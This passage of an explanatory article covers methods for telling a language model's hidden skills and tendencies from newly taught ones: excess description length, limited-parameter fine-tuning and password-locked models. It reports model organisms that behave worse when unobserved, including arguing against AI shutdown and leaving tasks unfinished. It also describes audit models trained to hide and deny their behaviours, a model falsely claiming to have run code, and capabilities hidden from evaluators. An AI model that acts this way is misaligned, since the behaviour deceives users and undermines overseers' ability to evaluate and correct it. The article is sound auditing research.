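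Drawing a small blue circle also combines skills in a much simpler way than solving a mathematics problem does. Size and colour can be set independently, so turning up both is enough. In a proof or a long calculation, each step depends on the ones before it, and the model has to choose which skill to use next. A base model might respond well to steering towards each of those skills and still be unable to use them in the right order.

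## Can the cost of learning tell a hidden skill from a new one?

Researchers can also test for a hidden skill by measuring how much a base model has to learn before it can do the task. A model that already has the skill may need only a few examples, while one that lacks it should need many more. Donoway and colleagues measure this learning in bits and call the quantity excess description length (EDL). It estimates how much of the information in a set of training answers helps the model with new questions.

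### Sending the answers one at a time

In the calculation, two people, Alice and Bob, have identical copies of the base model. Alice has n questions with their answers, and Bob has only the questions. They agree in advance on the whole training recipe, including the random seed.

Alice and Bob each run their copy of the model on the first question. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of p, Alice can send that answer in −log₂ p bits. Bob decodes it, and they both train their copies on it. The copies stay identical, so Alice and Bob can use the slightly better model to encode and decode the second answer, and they repeat this through the last answer.

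Bob now has everything Alice has, and he can go over the same examples again without receiving any more bits. Even the final model won't predict new answers perfectly. It needs L bits on average for each one, which is its test loss. EDL is the number of bits Alice sent minus the number that the final model would need for n new answers:

EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − nL

Here ℓᵢ is the cost of answer i just before the model trains on it.

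Suppose that five answers take 6, 4, 2, 1 and 1 bits to send, and that the final test loss is 0.8 bits per answer. Alice sent 14 bits and five new answers would take 4, so EDL is 10 bits, or two bits per example. If further passes over the data lower the test loss to 0.5, EDL rises to 11.5 although Alice sent nothing more. If Bob trains so long that the model starts to memorise and its test loss rises to 3, EDL is −1.

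Someone who already has the questions and the recipe can rebuild the fine-tuned model from the 14 bits, so the update's description length for that person is at most 14 bits. The 10 bits of EDL are an estimate of how much of the 14-bit message is useful beyond the training set, and nobody could send them as a message of their own.

### Random answers and decisive examples

Subtracting nL removes whatever the model can't apply to new questions. In the earlier example, each of 1,000 invented names has a random eight-digit number. Alice needs about 26.6 bits to encode each number, because training on some names doesn't help with the others. Encoding the number for a new name with the final model would take at least as many bits, so EDL is about zero even if the model has memorised all 26,600 bits. Donoway and colleagues report that EDL fell to almost zero when they randomly shuffled the answers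 in their training data.

A low EDL therefore doesn't mean that the fine-tune added little information. Pletenev and colleagues taught a Llama model 500 facts, and the EDL of such a fine-tune would be close to zero if the test questions were about other facts. A low EDL suggests a hidden skill only if the test score also improves a lot.

That can happen when one example is enough to identify the rule the model should follow, as in the earlier case of eight equally likely rules. If each rule gives a different answer to every question, the first correct answer takes three bits to encode, and later ones take none. The total EDL is three bits, but the model saves three bits on every new question.

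A yes-or-no answer is less informative on average. If only one of the eight rules predicts "yes", a "yes" carries three bits and identifies the rule, but a "no" carries only 0.19 bits and leaves seven rules possible. The average is 0.54 bits. Donoway and colleagues write at one point that an answer can share more information with the rule than the answer's own entropy, which is the average number of bits it carries. That is impossible, because the information two quantities share can't exceed the entropy of either one. The mistake matters little for language models, since a written answer has many possible values and can easily carry enough bits to choose among eight rules.

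### How the cost per example changes

Donoway and colleagues expect EDL per example to change differently in elicitation and teaching as the training set grows. In the eight-rule case, the first example supplies all three bits, so EDL per example is 3/n and falls steadily. Their model of teaching assumes instead that a task has K separate parts, such as K words to translate. The fine-tuned model learns each part from one example, which saves Δ bits whenever that part comes up again. On average,

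EDL ≈ KΔ[1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)]

The table compares the eight-rule case with a task of 100 parts that save five bits each.

| Training examples | EDL per example, one of eight rules | EDL per example, 100 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 bits | 0.23 bits |
| 50 | 0.06 bits | 0.90 bits |
| 180 | 0.02 bits | 1.49 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.003 bits | 0.50 bits |

After ten examples, the model has learned about ten parts, but nine out of ten new questions need a part it hasn't seen. Little of what Alice sent is useful yet. As the model learns more parts, what it has learned applies to more of the new questions, and EDL per example rises. It peaks when n is about 1.8 times K, then falls because most further examples repeat parts the model already knows.

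Donoway and colleagues report that both patterns appeared in experiments on arithmetic and reasoning with Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories-1B models. EDL per example fell steadily in elicitation and rose at first in teaching. They give no data for these results, which they present as a preview of a companion study. *Bits That Count* (2026), which is probably that study, also reports distinct patterns for elicitation and teaching, in tasks that include reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. It finds that a few bits from a single example can often bring out much of a model's best performance.

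These patterns are hard to interpret because EDL depends only on how quickly the loss falls. In the 100-part task, the average test loss falls exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 for every 100 examples. Any other single pass through the data with the same loss curve would have the same EDL. For instance, if the base model already had the skill but a low learning rate delayed its appearance, EDL per example would rise first, as it does in teaching. The range of training set sizes also matters, because an experimenter whose smallest set had 200 examples would see only the fall in EDL per example, even while teaching a model 100 new things.

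A model that lacks a skill may learn the format of the answers, such as beginning with "The answer is", within a few examples, long before it gets any answers right. This can make EDL per example fall early in teaching, as it does in elicitation. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that depends on the skill, such as the final number.

### Bits per trained parameter

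To compare EDL with the size of the update, Donoway and colleagues divide it by the number of trained parameters. They then look for the value at which a small adapter starts to do worse than full fine-tuning. In their preview, this happens at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per parameter in elicitation and above 1 bit per parameter in teaching. *Bits That Count* says that such capacity limits can predict when LoRA will fall short of full fine-tuning, as it did in Biderman and colleagues' experiments on large amounts of raw text.

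The lower threshold for elicitation means that it needs more trained parameters per bit. At 0.05 bits per parameter, an elicitation fine-tune with an EDL of 5,000 bits needs 100,000 trained parameters. At one bit per parameter, a fine-tune that teaches a new skill and has an EDL of five million bits needs five million. Elicitation needs the smaller adapter in this example only because its EDL is a thousand times smaller.

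It is also unclear why the two thresholds differ. The models Allen-Zhu and Li trained could store about two bits of facts per parameter, so an adapter that has gained only 0.05 bits per parameter should have plenty of room left. One possible explanation is that the adapter also stores details of the training examples, which EDL doesn't count. If each of 10,000 training answers contained ten bits of arbitrary wording, the adapter would have 100,000 bits to memorise, or one bit for each of the 100,000 parameters in the example. Donoway and colleagues regard the thresholds as empirical and say that their theoretical basis is an open question.

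### Teaching part of the skill first

All of these findings could be circular. If researchers call a fine-tune "elicitation" because the model learned from few bits, they can't then claim to have discovered that elicitation takes few bits. They need separate evidence of what the base model could already do.

Donoway and colleagues first taught a model a skill that the target task requires, such as multiplication in operator notation, and then measured how much information the model needed to learn the target task. The earlier training lowered the information thresholds by a factor of about 10 to 100, and EDL changed from the teaching pattern to the elicitation pattern. *Bits That Count* likewise reports that controlled experiments causally link these patterns to what the model already knew.

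Here the researchers know the base model's history because they created it, so they don't have to infer it from how easily the model learns. Both conditions also use the same target task, as Aghajanyan and colleagues' measurements during pretraining did, so the task's difficulty can't explain why one model learns it far more quickly than the other.

The earlier training might help for reasons other than the skill itself, since practicing multiplication also gets a model used to reading digits and giving short numerical answers. A good control would be to teach the model something unrelated, such as addition or copying numbers, in the same format and for the same number of steps. If only the multiplication training lowered the cost of learning, the skill would be the most likely reason.

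Even with that control, the experiment supports inferring easy learning from prior skill, but evaluators need to infer prior skill from easy learning. Learning can also be easy because the missing skill is simple. A model might learn from a handful of examples to answer every question with the third letter of the question's second word, even if it had never done so before and no prompt without examples or an explanation would have made it do so. It would already be able to find words and spell them, but it would lack the rule that combines those abilities. Low EDL is therefore better evidence that the base model was close to having a skill than that it already had it.

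How close the model was to having the skill also depends on which model counts as the base model. Suppose the target task takes 100,000 bits to teach from scratch but only 2,000 after training on multiplication. The second round of training alone would count as eliciting the skill, but both rounds together would count as teaching it.

### When learning is slow

High EDL is also uncertain evidence that a skill was absent because, as Donoway and colleagues stress, EDL depends on the training algorithm. In the example with five answers, a lower learning rate might have meant that they took 6, 5.5, 5, 4.5 and 4 bits to encode, or 25 in total. If further passes brought the test loss down to the same 0.8 bits, EDL would be 21 instead of 10, even though the base model, examples and final score were the same. Comparisons between models or tasks therefore need to use the same algorithm, though a single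 learning rate may suit one model much better than another.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives other mundane reasons why SFT might fail to bring out a skill. SFT might need more examples than the evaluator has. A model might also perform a task best using a strategy no human uses, so training it to imitate human solutions could make it perform worse than it can. In that case EDL would measure how hard the human method is to learn, and would be little evidence about the method the model already had.

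EDL also covers only supervised training. Morris and colleagues used RL for their 13-number result, so Alice would have no example answers to send. The bits of reward estimated earlier are a different quantity from EDL. Donoway and colleagues say that extending EDL to RL and preference training requires further work.

EDL is an average over test questions, so a skill that few of them require can have little effect on it. A rule that saves ten bits on 1% of questions contributes only 0.1 bits to the average. This is a problem for safety testing, where a dangerous skill may matter in only a few situations. The test set would need to focus on those.

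EDL also doesn't measure understanding. It would rise whether a model had found a general method or a superficial pattern that happens to hold in the test set. A model that could already do the task perfectly would have almost no EDL, because it would have no room to improve. Results vary with the choice and order of the examples, so Donoway and colleagues suggest reporting a margin of error, especially for small training sets.

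### Training only some of the parameters

Another test keeps the training data fixed and limits how many parameters can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* suggested that the number of trained parameters might help distinguish elicitation from teaching. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, apply a similar idea to tendencies rather than capabilities. Most chatbots can flatter a user if asked, but an auditor wants to know whether a model tends to do so in some situation that nobody has thought to test.

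Their method selects a random fraction p of the trainable parameters and trains only those, usually for 100 steps, on blatant examples of the behaviour. Another language model then scores how strongly the fine-tuned model shows the behaviour on new prompts. To allow for behaviours that are hard to learn even with full training, Kane and colleagues calculate

R = score after training a fraction p / score after training all the parameters

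If training 5% of the parameters produces a score of 40 and training all of them produces 80, R is 0.5. If the model already has the behaviour, R should be high even when only a small fraction of the parameters is trained. The parameters may belong to the model or to a LoRA adapter.

To test this, they gave five copies of Qwen3-8B known hidden behaviours. Each copy behaved well unless its system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, indicated that nobody would review its answers. In that case, one copy ignored flaws in the user's reasoning, another gave practical advice without mentioning an obvious danger, a third left tasks unfinished, a fourth argued against shutting down AI systems, and the fifth recommended quick fixes that would do harm later. Each copy had a control model that learned to respond well to the same user messages whatever the system prompt said.

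Kane and colleagues then fine-tuned each pair on 450 examples of the relevant behaviour, without the system prompt that triggered it. When they trained 5% of the parameters, the model with the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its control in all five pairs. The difference was largest when they trained between 3% and 10% of the parameters for most behaviours, and between 10% and 50% for unfinished tasks. When they trained too few parameters, the models learned nothing.

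They also trained all five models on all five behaviours. With 5% of the parameters, four of the models recovered nearly all of their own hidden behaviour but not the other behaviours. The fifth model's hidden behaviour was leaving tasks unfinished. None of the five learned that behaviour well, perhaps because its examples were lists, while those for the other behaviours were ordinary prose.

Kane and colleagues report that ten prompting attacks failed to distinguish the models from their controls. But those attacks tried to make a model admit or explain its behaviour, for example by starting its reply with "Honestly, the real reason I do this is", rather than to provoke the behaviour. A system prompt saying that nobody would check the answers would probably have revealed it immediately. Limited-parameter fine-tuning spares an auditor from guessing this trigger, but the auditor does have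 to guess the behaviour and write examples of it.

### Hidden behaviours that others created or found

A stricter test used AuditBench, a collection of models that other researchers had built from Qwen3-14B by training them to have a hidden behaviour and not to confess to it. Kane and colleagues trained these models on examples that were related to each hidden behaviour but not the same. For instance, the examples for a model that invented references for claims about AI safety gave papers the wrong author. All seven models they tested learned the related behaviour more readily than the original Qwen3-14B did, and the difference was clearest when training changed 10% to 20% of the adapter's parameters.

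AuditBench has 13 such models, and Kane and colleagues excluded six that did not show their behaviour clearly enough. To qualify, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and much more often than the original Qwen model did. They set these criteria in advance, so they could not have picked the seven models because the method worked on them. But the excluded models include one that subtly favours Russian interests and another that subtly promotes itself. Auditors would want to catch behaviours like these, and the experiment did not test whether the method can.

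The method also detected behaviours that nobody had deliberately trained into a model. Earlier work had found that Gemma3-27b-it, a Google model, expresses apparent distress after several turns of conversation. In Gemma, training 15% to 25% of the adapter's parameters produced nearly as much distress as training all of them, but this was not true of an OLMo or a Qwen model of similar size. In a separate comparison, Gemma learned to express distress with about 5% of the parameters, but needed at least 25% to learn to reply in Greek or to mention birds in nearly every sentence. The exact percentage does not seem very stable, since the same behaviour took about 5% in one comparison and 15% to 25% in the other.

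The clearest result came from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A large automated search had found prompts that made this model falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the adapter's parameters trained, R was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours.

This comparison keeps the model fixed and changes the task, so differences between the tasks could explain the result. A claim to have run some code differs only slightly from an ordinary answer to a programming question. Safety training has probably taught the model not to insult users or recommend drugs, so fine-tuning may first have to overcome that training. The result fits the hypothesis that Qwen had a hidden tendency to make false claims about code, but that behaviour may also just have been the easiest of the three to learn. Training the same three behaviours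 into an otherwise similar model without the known tendency would help separate these explanations.

The differences in R disappear by definition when training can change all the parameters, because R is each score divided by the score from that full training, and so equals 1 for every model and behaviour. The AuditBench experiment measured how often the models showed the behaviour, as a raw rate, so it is better evidence that there is a useful middle range. When training can change enough parameters, even a model that never had a behaviour can learn it from a few hundred blatant examples.

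Kane and colleagues don't report how often the method raises false alarms or misses a hidden behaviour, and an auditor needs both rates to judge how much to conclude from a result. Suppose 5 of 100 candidate behaviours are hidden in a model, and the test detects 80% of those but also flags 10% of the rest. It would flag four real behaviours and about ten that the model doesn't have, so most of its alarms would be false. The method also doesn't identify the situation in which a hidden behaviour appears.

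### Skills locked behind a password

None of these experiments on tendencies shows that a small amount of training can reveal a hidden capability. Researchers can test that with password-locked models, which they train to do a task well only when the prompt contains a password. They know that a locked model has the skill because the password unlocks it. According to Kane and colleagues, a 2024 study by Greenblatt and colleagues found that a small amount of fine-tuning was enough to reveal such capabilities.

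Some ways of hiding a skill make it harder to recover. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary password-locked models with models whose skill they had hidden by circuit-breaking, a technique that disrupts the internal activity behind particular outputs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting alone recovered the hidden capability in both types of model, but steering did not. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken model's capability.

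An evaluator who had tried only prompts and steering on the coding task would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't write the code. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible for this reason. But fine-tuning can also teach new skills, so a good score afterward doesn't by itself show that the skill was there before. In their experiment, the password showed that it was, but an evaluator of an ordinary model has no password to try.

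Locked models would therefore be a good way to find out how often the difficulty of learning a skill misleads researchers about whether it is hidden or new. Researchers could take two copies of a model that lacks a skill, teach the skill to one copy and then lock it, and give the other copy a similar amount of unrelated training. They could then fine-tune both on the same examples and compare their EDL, or the number of parameters they need. Repeating this with many skills and several kinds of lock would give rates of false alarms and missed skills. If circuit-breaking made a hidden skill as hard to bring out as a new one is to teach, a high EDL or parameter count would be no evidence that a developer hadn't hidden the skill.
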